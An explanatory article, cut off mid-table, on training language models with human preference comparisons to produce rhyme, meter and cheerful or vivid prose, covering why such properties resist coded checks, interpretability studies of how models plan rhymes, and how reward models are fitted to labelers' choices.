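# Training language models with human preferences to produce rhyme, meter, sentiment and other properties that are hard to specify in code

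## Why rhyme, meter and mood are hard to specify in code

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. After training it on a large body of ordinary text, developers usually train it further to give its output more of a property they want. For some properties, they can write a program that scores each output, then train the model to raise the score. This works poorly for rhyme, meter and mood. Most readers can recognize a cheerful paragraph or a line of verse with an uneven rhythm, but no known rule picks out the same texts that readers do. Developers can instead ask people to compare outputs, and train the model using a prediction of their choices. How closely a rule can match readers' judgments differs a good deal among rhyme, meter and mood.

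### Rhyme

Rhyme comes closest to having a definition. The University of Bamberg's glossary entry *Rhyme* quotes the definition in Abrams and Harpham's textbook, in which standard English rhyme repeats the last stressed vowel and all the speech sounds that follow it. Handbooks usually add that the consonants before that vowel must differ, which rules out "leave" and "believe" because their stressed syllables sound the same.

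A program can apply this rule with a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the sounds and stresses of each word. It finds the last stressed vowel and cuts the word there. Let T(w) stand for the sounds from that vowel to the end of the word w, and C(w) for the consonants directly before the vowel. Two words a and b then rhyme when

T(a) = T(b) and C(a) ≠ C(b).

For "light" and "night", T is the vowel of "eye" followed by a t in both words, while C is l in one and n in the other, so the pair passes. The dictionary is necessary because spelling is a bad guide to rhyme, as with "sky" and "high", which rhyme but share no letters.

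"Love" and "prove" share their last three letters but fail the test because their vowels differ in modern speech, yet English poets used to rhyme them. Marlowe follows "Come live with me and be my love" with a line that ends on "prove". According to Harvard's *Some Minor Vowel Changes*, a teaching handout, the two words rhymed in 1599, when "love" usually had a short vowel but also had a variant with the long vowel of "prove". Shakespeare ends Sonnet 154 with the same pair, which Oxford University Press' *How did Shakespeare originally sound?* (2016) lists among the endings that puzzle modern readers. The linguist David Crystal writes in *Shakespeare in Period Speech* that Shakespeare's work contains hundreds of these lost rhymes. A checker that uses a modern dictionary marks them all as mistakes. Whether a sonnet written today may still use them depends on tradition, which a phonetic check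 can't assess.

Accent causes the same trouble among living speakers. In *Deep-speare*, Lau, Cohn and colleagues (2018) built an early neural network for writing sonnets and checked its rhymes against the Carnegie Mellon pronouncing dictionary. "Queen" and "been" don't rhyme in the dictionary, which the researchers counted as an error. But the dictionary records American speech, in which "been" usually sounds like "bin". Meanwhile, "spaghetti" and "already" rhyme perfectly for many Americans, who pronounce the t and the d alike.

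*Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse* (Uthus, Voitovich and Mical, 2021) describes more mundane problems with the same dictionary, found while building a Google tool that suggests lines in the manner of classic American poets. "Read" has two pronunciations, depending on tense. Paul Laurence Dunbar's dialect line "W'en daih's chillun in de house" is full of words that no dictionary lists. A user might end a line on "$.50", which needs a rhyme for "cents". The team fixed the lookup by switching to software that works out pronunciation from context. They also loosened the rhyme rule so that the tool could offer imperfect rhymes alongside perfect ones.

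Experts disagree about how loosely to define rhyme. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) gave 100 poems in each of seven languages to two expert annotators per language, who marked every pair of rhyming lines. Agreement, measured by the F1 score, would be 1 if both annotators marked exactly the same pairs. It was 0.88 for English and ranged from 0.86 for French to 0.96 for Russian. Some disagreements were about near rhymes such as "memory" and "amity", which share little more than a final unstressed vowel. More were about how far apart rhyming lines can be. One French annotator linked lines as far as 20 apart, while the other never went beyond 6. Plecháč and colleagues conclude that the target for a rhyme program should be the level of agreement between people, since a program that matched one annotator perfectly would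 only copy that person's habits.

A poem can pass a rhyme checker and still be boring. If every couplet ends on "light" and "night", the checker gives each one full marks, even after a reader has stopped enjoying the rhyme. A programmer could subtract points for repetition, but that would also penalize villanelles and many songs, which repeat whole lines by design.

### Meter

Meter is the pattern of strong and weak syllables that a line of verse follows. The commonest unit in English is the iamb, a weak syllable and then a strong one, and iambic pentameter has five of these units, or feet, in a line. Lau and colleagues use the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 as their example of a regular line:

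shall I | com-PARE | thee TO | a SUM | mer's DAY

The line has ten syllables and five beats, but even here the meter doesn't quite match speech. It puts a beat on "to", which few people would stress when reading aloud.

Hamlet's most famous line fits less well:

to BE | or NOT | to BE | that IS | the QUES | tion

The line "To be, or not to be, that is the question" ends with an unstressed eleventh syllable, which critics call a feminine ending. A program that requires ten syllables would reject it. Guides also disagree about where the fourth beat falls. The Utah Shakespeare Festival's *Hamlet* puts it on "is", while EBSCO's *Iambic pentameter* puts it on "that", which reverses the foot. Neither reading is odd. The University of Pennsylvania's *Learning to Scan* explains that pentameter provides ten positions, but lines often have more than ten syllables, and stress does not always fall on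 the strong positions.

A programmer can write the exceptions into the rule. *Metrical Tagging in the Wild* (Haider, 2021) does this for English and German. Its rules treat a weak final syllable as optional, and they have separate labels for lines with a reversed first foot and lines with an extra weak syllable inside them. Each exception lets the checker accept more good lines but also some clumsy ones, and a checker with enough exceptions will accept a fair amount of prose. Haider's rules also start from syllables that somebody has already marked as strong or weak, and this marking, called scansion, is harder than applying the rules.

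People mark meter fairly consistently. Two of Haider's annotators, working separately on six English poems, reached a kappa of .94 on single syllables and .87 on whole lines. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. When the annotators instead marked how heavily a natural reading would accent each syllable, whole-line agreement on ten poems was only .66. Some lines have two good scansions. Haider's example is Schiller's ballad "Die Bürgschaft", whose lines divide equally well into feet with the beat in the middle or into a mixture of two- and three-syllable feet with the beat at the end.

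Meter can be hard to specify in code even when the tradition wrote its rules down. Ottoman court poetry uses a meter called aruz, in which each pattern fixes a sequence of long and short positions, and a syllable counts as long if it has a long vowel or ends in a consonant. These rules are hard for a program to apply because modern Turkish spelling leaves out most of the marks for long vowels, and because the poets took liberties, such as stretching a short syllable to fill a long position. Tiryaki (2026), in *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry*, built a system that proposes several older spellings for each word, lists every reading those spellings allow, and picks the most probable one. The system learned its probabilities from poems whose editors had printed the name of the meter.

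Tiryaki's system scanned 77.6% of lines fully correctly in a test of 500 lines by poets whose work was not in the training data. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 scanned 63.6% correctly, and an earlier scanner with fixed rules, which Tiryaki rebuilt and supplied with restored spellings, scanned 26.8%. Naming the meter of a whole poem was easier (99.9%), because a few odd lines do not hide the pattern of the rest. When given scholarly texts with the long vowels marked, Tiryaki's system rose to 90.6% and the fixed rules to 34.4%. Most of the gap therefore comes from how exceptions are handled, not from spelling. Exceptions are routine in this poetry, where 28% of the Turkish syllables in long positions are short by the system's own estimate. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because three language models, including Claude Opus 5.5, produced the reference answers. However,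 those models were given the scholarly text and the meter, and Tiryaki accepted 95.5% of the 200 lines checked by hand.

A program that misreads a line's meter may also give that line the wrong score in training. Even perfect scansion would not be enough, because good poets depart from the pattern on purpose. Lau and colleagues had a professor of English literature, who was also a member of the team, rate quatrains from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Their full system scored higher than the human poets on rhyme (4.43 against 4.10) and meter (4.10 against 3.87), but much lower on readability (2.70 against 4.80) and emotion (2.90 against 4.37). Ranking those poems by form alone would therefore have put the system first. The study had only one rater and tested a small network from 2018, and the differences in rhyme and meter were small compared with the spread of the ratings.

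### Mood

Mood has no counterpart to the phonetic rule. The simplest program uses two lists of words, adding a point for each happy word and subtracting one for each sad word. It would score "Wonderful, the train is late again" as cheerful because of the word "wonderful". It would subtract points from "She wept when the doctor told her the tumor was gone" for "wept" and "tumor", though she is probably weeping from relief. Rules for negation would help with "not happy" but not with these two sentences, because a reader judges their mood by knowing that late trains are annoying and that a tumor's disappearance is good news.

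A better option is a classifier, a network that learns from thousands of labeled examples which texts are positive, so nobody has to write the lists. Product reviews are a convenient source of examples because the star rating serves as the label. But a network trained on them learns how satisfied customers write. A classifier that has seen only reviews probably won't recognize that "The knife was sharp and did exactly what he needed", which would be praise in a review, is menacing in a thriller.

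Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained one model to write cheerful fiction using the score of an Amazon review classifier and another using human comparisons. People preferred the second model's text 77% of the time. But people also disagree about mood. When the researchers picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A present-day language model asked to rate the mood would catch most of the ironies above, but it is also a trained network, and nobody can write out its judgment as a rule.

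### What a program can check

A short program can fully check some properties of a text, such as whether a poem has fourteen lines, whether each line begins with a given letter, or whether the word "moon" appears. Programs can only partly check rhyme and meter. They reliably catch a couplet that ends on "day" and "orange", or a pentameter line of seventeen syllables, and these checks are useful enough that some researchers train models on them. But much of the verse that people admire uses near rhymes, rhymes that depend on older or regional pronunciation, or deliberate variation, and the results of the checks are doubtful in those cases.

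Cheerfulness, vividness and humor depend on judgment alone. So does the quality of a rhyme, which includes whether the second word is surprising, whether it suits the meaning, and whether the poet has distorted the sentence to reach it. A trainer who wants good verse therefore wants the same line to have some properties that code can partly check, such as whether words rhyme, and others that it can't check at all.

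### The method in outline

Training for such properties starts from a pretrained model, a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. The user supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time. Because the model gives every possible continuation a probability, researchers also call it a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. Fine-tuning is further training that shifts the probabilities, for example to make cheerful continuations more likely.

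Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on human preferences in three steps. First, people called labelers read several outputs for the same prompt and choose the one that shows the desired property most strongly. Next, a second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any output a score that predicts what labelers would choose. Finally, the language model, called the policy, is trained to produce outputs that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

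The method took its modern form in work on robots and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that a person can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. Labelers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The team asked for comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave numerical scores. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, and on one of them, Qbert, the system never got past the first level.

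In the researchers' best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, a formula that multiplied backward rotation by a weighted mix of height and other quantities. The robot trained with this formula did flip, but a lot less elegantly, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The learned reward also had weaknesses. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training, a model playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Collecting new comparisons throughout training guarded against this.

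Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models, starting with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that robots and Atari games do not capture the complexity of language. The researchers wanted tasks for which programmed rewards poorly approximate the real goal, and they chose cheerful prose, vivid description and summaries.

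## What a pretrained model already knows about sound and feeling

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 comparisons to make a model write more cheerfully. Picking the best of four continuations conveys at most two bits, so 5,000 picks convey at most 10,000 bits, the storage needed for 1,250 characters of text. That is too little to teach a network English pronunciation or the vocabulary of happiness. The comparisons can work only if the pretrained model already distinguishes cheerful text from gloomy text, so that training mostly has to make cheerful text more frequent. The method's limits therefore depend on what the model learned during pretraining.

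### Mood

Early evidence that pretrained models learn about sentiment came in 2017, when Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The network was given no sentiment labels, yet one of its 4,096 units, which became known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

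A reviewer who has complained for three sentences will probably go on complaining, so a network that keeps track of the tone predicts the next words better. Tone also helps with predicting fiction and letters, and larger models trained on all kinds of text represent moods too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear when the text involves a particular concept. Some features stand for single words, and others for sentiments or steps in an argument.

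Sound is a harder case. Writers put their feelings into words, but they rarely write down how the words sound.

### How tokens hide sound

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. "Night" may become one number and "light" another, and those numbers don't show that the words share four letters or a vowel sound.

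In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) checked how often three tokenizers keep words from a rhyming set whole. Google's Gemma 2 keeps 72% of them whole, while Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 keep 51%. The pieces of a split word may not show the rhyme either. Gemma 2 cuts "flair" into "fla" and "ir", "glare" into "g" and "lare", and "despair" into "des" and "pair", so the three rhyming words end in different tokens.

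*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026) describes further obstacles in Greek. A tokenizer may split "parápono" (complaint) as par-áp-ono, although its syllables are pa-rá-po-no. Greek spelling has also lagged behind speech for centuries and now has six ways to write the sound "ee", so two words may sound identical but share no final letters. The words "agapó" (I love) and "xéro" (I know) both end in an o, but they do not rhyme because the stress falls on different syllables.

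A language model can learn about sound indirectly, from text. Its training data contains dictionaries with pronunciations, phonetic misspellings, puns and a lot of rhyming verse, and it predicts the last word of a couplet better if it has learned which words rhyme.

### Recalling a pronunciation and using it

A pretrained model may know how a word sounds and still fail to use that knowledge. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested this in Chinese, because Chinese characters reveal less about pronunciation than alphabetic spelling does. Most models were very good at writing single characters in pinyin, the standard romanization, and generally beat the people who took the same test.

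In the next task, Yue and colleagues replaced the characters in common four-character Chinese idioms with others that sound the same, and asked for the original idiom. People recovered nearly all of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recovered 61.8%. When the researchers tested the task as two separate steps, GPT-4o correctly converted 99.6% of the altered idioms to pinyin, and found the original idiom 94.6% of the time when given the correct pinyin. Doing both steps in sequence should therefore succeed about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946). Yue and colleagues conclude that models have only weak direct links between words that sound alike, and do better when they go through a written form of the pronunciation.

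Rhyming showed the same gap. The models received a line from a song and had to write a sentence that rhymed with it without copying its ending. GPT-4o managed this 82.7% of the time when one syllable had to rhyme, and 7.2% when the last two did. DeepSeek-V3 scored similarly, at 81.6% and 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 97.0% and 84.8%. DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same pretrained model, so the pronunciations were probably available to both, and the reasoning let R1 apply them one syllable at a time.

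R1's mistakes fit this explanation. It sometimes lost track of which character came second to last, and sometimes rhymed "qù" with "gǔ", whose vowels look the same in pinyin but sound different. Reasoning made the small model Qwen3-8B worse at one-syllable rhymes. Its score fell from 39.9% to 12.6% with reasoning switched on, because it often got stuck repeating itself.

In Greek, too, scores swung with the way the question was put. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina asked eight models to classify pairs of rhyming lines, chiefly by whether the stress falls on the last, second-last or third-last syllable. Their summary gives Claude 3.7 about 40% and says that Claude 4.5 reached 54% only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their detailed results are less tidy:

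| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme types explained | 7.7% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Explained, with examples | 7.7% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 50.0% | 42.3% | 46.2% |
| Reasoning, with examples | 26.9% | 30.8% | 53.8% |

Claude 4.5 did as well with a plain explanation of the rhyme types as with reasoning and examples. Only GPT-4o clearly needed to reason. All these figures are rough. They correspond to 26 test items, although the paper reports 40, so one answer moves a score by almost four points. Some answers marked wrong were stray words such as "OF" and "BETWEEN", which suggests that the scoring program did not always find the model's answer. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

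### Planning a rhyme in Claude

To write a couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first and makes sense in its sentence. The model could write word by word and look for a rhyme near the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme before starting the line and build the sentence toward it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the word "rabbit" back through the model using a second network that imitates it with 30 million easier-to-interpret features. The trace led to the line break, which the model processes as its own token. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

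The trace is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the team tested it by changing the model's internal activity. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model often ended the line on "habit" instead and changed the sentence to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a "green" feature from a different poem there, the line ended on "green" even though that does not rhyme. Injecting it at any other token had no effect. The plan also affected words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable, because a comparison is a natural way to get from hunger to a rabbit.

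The team repeated the injection on 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended on the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem about rain, injecting "rabbit" made the line end on "hare", which suggests the feature represents the animal more than the sound of its name.

This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may have produced those poems without planning. They also chose to report cases where their tracing method worked, and they estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

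### Planning in open models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic keeps its parameters private. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) Several researchers have therefore looked for planning in models that anyone can download.

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts. Forward planning means forming a representation of a later word at an earlier position. Backward planning means using that representation to choose the words in between so that the ending fits. A model could plan forward without planning backward, but the words before its rhymes would then tend not to lead up to them.

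They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king" or "light". To push a model from one family to another, they added a steering vector to its internal activity at a single token near the end of the first line. To turn "sick" rhymes into "pain" rhymes, for example, the vector was

v = 1.5 × (A_pain − A_sick),

where A_pain is the model's average activity at that token over 85 first lines that rhyme with "pain", and A_sick is the same average for lines that rhyme with "sick".

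In most models, steering worked about as often as the model rhymed without it. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed a line ending on "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The wording changes several words before the rhyme, as expected under backward planning. In another test, the researchers hid the first line, deleted the last word of the second, and had the model fill it in. Every model picked a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words led toward the rhyme.

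Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found much less backward planning. They gave Qwen3 models of different sizes 985 first lines, had them write the second line of each couplet, and checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. Accuracy generally rose with size and reached about 60% at 14 billion parameters. When matching vowels were enough to count as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page", the 14-billion-parameter model reached 80% and the 8-billion-parameter model passed 70%. After "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) ended its line on "kind", while the 14-billion-parameter model ended on "death".

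Hanna and Ameisen also steered the models toward new rhymes, and the larger ones switched about 40% of the time. Steering changed the words before the rhyme too, but those changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. A steered model produced it equally often when the researchers gave it the old wording. Tracing the 14-billion-parameter model showed why. It wrote most of the second line with little influence from the rhyme. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line led it to look back at the last word of the first line and take the rhyme sound from there. It occasionally prepared a short phrase, such as "in the" before "night", but rarely anything longer.

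These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. But a change there alters the model's record of the sound it has to match, so it would switch the rhyme even in a model that uses that word only when its line is nearly finished. Such a model could also pass the test with the hidden first line by preparing only the last few words. A change at the line break is more informative because it works only if the model has already copied the rhyme there and later reads that copy. Maar and colleagues saw a strong effect at the line break only in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

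Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break more closely. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from the activity there. In the largest model of each of three families, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the token after it, so the information was present. To find out whether the models used it, Ma and Rui ran each one on two first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one token from one run into the other and counted how often the rhyme switched:

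| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 relied on the line break. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did not, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Each percentage is based on only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between 67% and the other figures in that column is too large for the choice of lines to explain. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, most of the effect passed through five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another.

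Smaller models seem to do nothing with the rhyme at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested pretrained models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and tried to copy the Claude experiment as closely as public tools allow. Injecting "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 open the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change. One typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's own rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation of it.

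The studies agree that fairly small models represent rhyme sounds internally and that these representations influence what the models write. The studies disagree about how early a model commits to a rhyme. The timing matters because a trainer can more easily get natural-sounding rhymes from a model that prepares for them.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions

Some of this ability may come from later training. Developers often release both a pretrained version of a model and an instruction-tuned version, which they have fine-tuned to follow requests. Maar and colleagues tested both versions of nearly every model and found that the instruction-tuned ones generally rhymed better. An instruction-tuned model could even rhyme better than a much larger pretrained one. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters rhymed better than the pretrained Llama and Qwen models, and slightly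 better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 8 billion.

Hanna and Ameisen compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 on grammar instead of couplets, with mixed results. The pretrained versions were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun they had not yet written, which takes a small amount of planning. The instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" or "are" in sentences that involved subtraction, perhaps because instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Instruction tuning does not seem to improve planning in general.

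The prompt may explain part of the difference in rhyming. Maar and colleagues introduced each first line with the words "A rhyming couplet:", which an instruction-tuned model treats as a request. A pretrained model treats them as the start of a document that may continue without rhyming. Jacopin's pretrained models never rhymed when given a bare prompt, but they rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt was a rhyming poem of four lines with the ending missing.

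### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

Jacopin's jump from 0% to 78% is an example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Prompting is the simplest way to do this. It changes only the text the model continues, not the model's parameters, so the effect disappears when the prompt is removed.

Another way is to draw many outputs and keep the best. If a model produces a good couplet with probability p, the chance of at least one good couplet in n independent tries is

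1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries, but a person or program has to recognize the good couplet.

Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina asked models for short Greek poems with a specified type of rhyme. A program checked each draft against phonetic rules and sent the errors back to the model, for up to 15 attempts. With these checks, Claude 3.7's success rate rose from 3.8% to 73.1%, and GPT-4o's from 0% to 42.3%. Fifteen independent tries at 3.8% would succeed about 44% of the time, so the error messages probably helped Claude 3.7, although that estimate is shaky because it rests on one poem in 26. The low starting figures also understate how well the models could rhyme. For example, the checker rejected one Claude 3.7 draft that rhymed but also matched the consonants before the stressed vowel, which the request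 had ruled out.

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters so that the wanted output becomes likely on the first try, without a special prompt. The change can also affect outputs where nobody wants it, which may be why some chatbots rhyme even when told not to. In RLHF, if none of the model's samples rhyme, labelers have no rhymes to prefer, so training can't reinforce rhyming unless near rhymes offer a path toward full ones. A model that rhymes one time in twenty is therefore a much better starting point than one that never does.

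Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new if it provides enough information. A developer could train the model on a pronouncing dictionary, or have a program check millions of the model's rhymes against the dictionary and reward the correct ones. Either method would supply facts about pronunciation that 5,000 human choices could not.

It is often hard to tell whether training added an ability or made an existing one more frequent. If a better prompt or a few hundred samples would have produced the behavior before training, then training mainly made it more frequent. But if nobody managed to produce it before training, the ability may have been missing or the attempts may have been poor. For example, GPT-4o classified 7.7% of the Greek rhymes correctly when given only a plain explanation of rhyme types, and 50% when asked to reason step by step. A researcher who had tried only the first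 prompt might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

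## Turning human comparisons into a reward model

A language model needs a reward for every sample it writes during training, and Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote two million samples in each run. People could judge only a few thousand, so the reward model's scores had to be used in place of their choices. A mistake in the labels, or in how the reward model fits them, therefore affects the text that the language model writes.

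### What the labeler sees

For each question in the sentiment task, the labeler read a passage of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, and picked one of four continuations written by the language model. Each continuation ended at a period after 16 to 24 tokens.

In one passage, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The pretrained model's continuations included "Hello, I'm Pearl and this is my friend, Mike" and "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" A labeler who gets a set like this has to choose one, even though neither of these is particularly happy or sad.

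The instructions asked for the most positive and happy continuation. Labelers had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by the events and descriptions. They also had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its attitude was positive. This adds offensiveness as a second criterion, and the labels don't show which criterion decided a choice.

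For the other style task, labelers chose the most vividly descriptive continuation. They judged how many physical details it had and how vivid they were, and looked for a strong sense of how the scene looks, sounds or smells. Abstract facts did not count, and there was no rule about offensive content. Written instructions could not settle every case, so the researchers also gave labelers examples with the researchers' own labels. One section of the paper says there were about 50 examples, and another says about 100.

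### Choices instead of ratings

In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated each continuation from 1 to 10. Ratings can convey more than a choice because they show how far apart the options are. But two good labelers often used the scale differently, so the team had to convert between their scales. Scores also tended to bunch at values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by, for example, always answering 7. Finally, the ratings drifted during training because labelers adjusted to the language model's changing output, so the same text could get a different score later.

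A choice depends only on the options on the screen, which avoids most of these problems. The team showed four options because reading the passage takes time, and a labeler who has read it can judge four continuations almost as easily as two. In simulation, Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

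According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, labelers now commonly mark how strongly they prefer one response to another, for example on a five-point scale. Developers usually keep only which response the labeler preferred. Meta also used the strength of the preference when training Llama 2 but stopped for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk, according to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*.

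### From choices to scores

The reward model has to give every continuation a score, although no labeler supplied one. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that relates scores to choices. If options A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where exp(r) is e to the power r. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

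For a choice among four options, the formula becomes a softmax, which divides each option's exponential by the sum of all four:

P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)).

Training then minimizes a loss, a number that is large when the reward model gave the labeler's actual choice a low probability:

loss = −log P(b).

Suppose the reward model gives four continuations scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the labeler picks the first:

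| Continuation | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.58 | up 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | down 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 | down 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | down 0.08 |

The loss is −log 0.58, or about 0.55. The last column is the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which determines how hard training pushes that score. If the labeler had picked the fourth continuation, the loss would have been about 2.55, and training would have pushed the fourth score up in proportion to 0.92 and the first down in proportion to 0.58. The reward model therefore changes more when the labeler makes an unlikely choice.

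Ziegler and colleagues print the loss without its minus sign, presumably by mistake, since minimizing that version would lower the score of whatever labelers chose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up project at OpenAI, includes the minus sign in its version of the loss for pairs.

Labelers can also rank all the options. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, they ranked four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training examples too closely and predicting new ones worse. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem.

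### Building the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from a copy of the pretrained model. At each token, their version of GPT-2 represents the text so far as 1,280 numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The reward model instead combines these numbers into one score:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y),

where x is the passage, y is the continuation, h is the list of 1,280 numbers and w is a list of 1,280 weights. The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the copy. A few thousand labels can be enough for this because the copy already represents mood.

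The team used each label only once to avoid overfitting, so 5,000 labels in batches of eight gave just 625 updates. The results of such short training depend a lot on chance. Stiennon and colleagues trained 3 to 10 reward models at each setting and kept the best one, because both the random starting weights and the order of the data affected the results.

The labelers' choices constrain only the differences between scores for continuations of the same passage. Adding the same constant to all the scores in the example above changes no probability, so 102, 101, 100.5 and 100 would fit equally well. The constant could also differ from passage to passage, because labelers never compare continuations of different passages. We can't tell from their choices whether the happiest continuation of a funeral scene is happier than the gloomiest continuation of a wedding. The reward model will still score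 both, but no label directly compares them.

After fitting the reward model, Ziegler and colleagues normalized it so that scores for the pretrained model's samples had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation above the pretrained model's average. The scale matters because later training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. If all the scores doubled, that penalty would count for half as much. The scale also affects how severe a fixed reward is, such as the −1 they gave to any continuation without a period in the right place. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

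### How often labelers agree

To measure agreement, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of the questions to five labelers each. Two of the researchers then answered 100 of these questions themselves. On the sentiment task, they chose the same continuation this often:

| Who is compared | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% |
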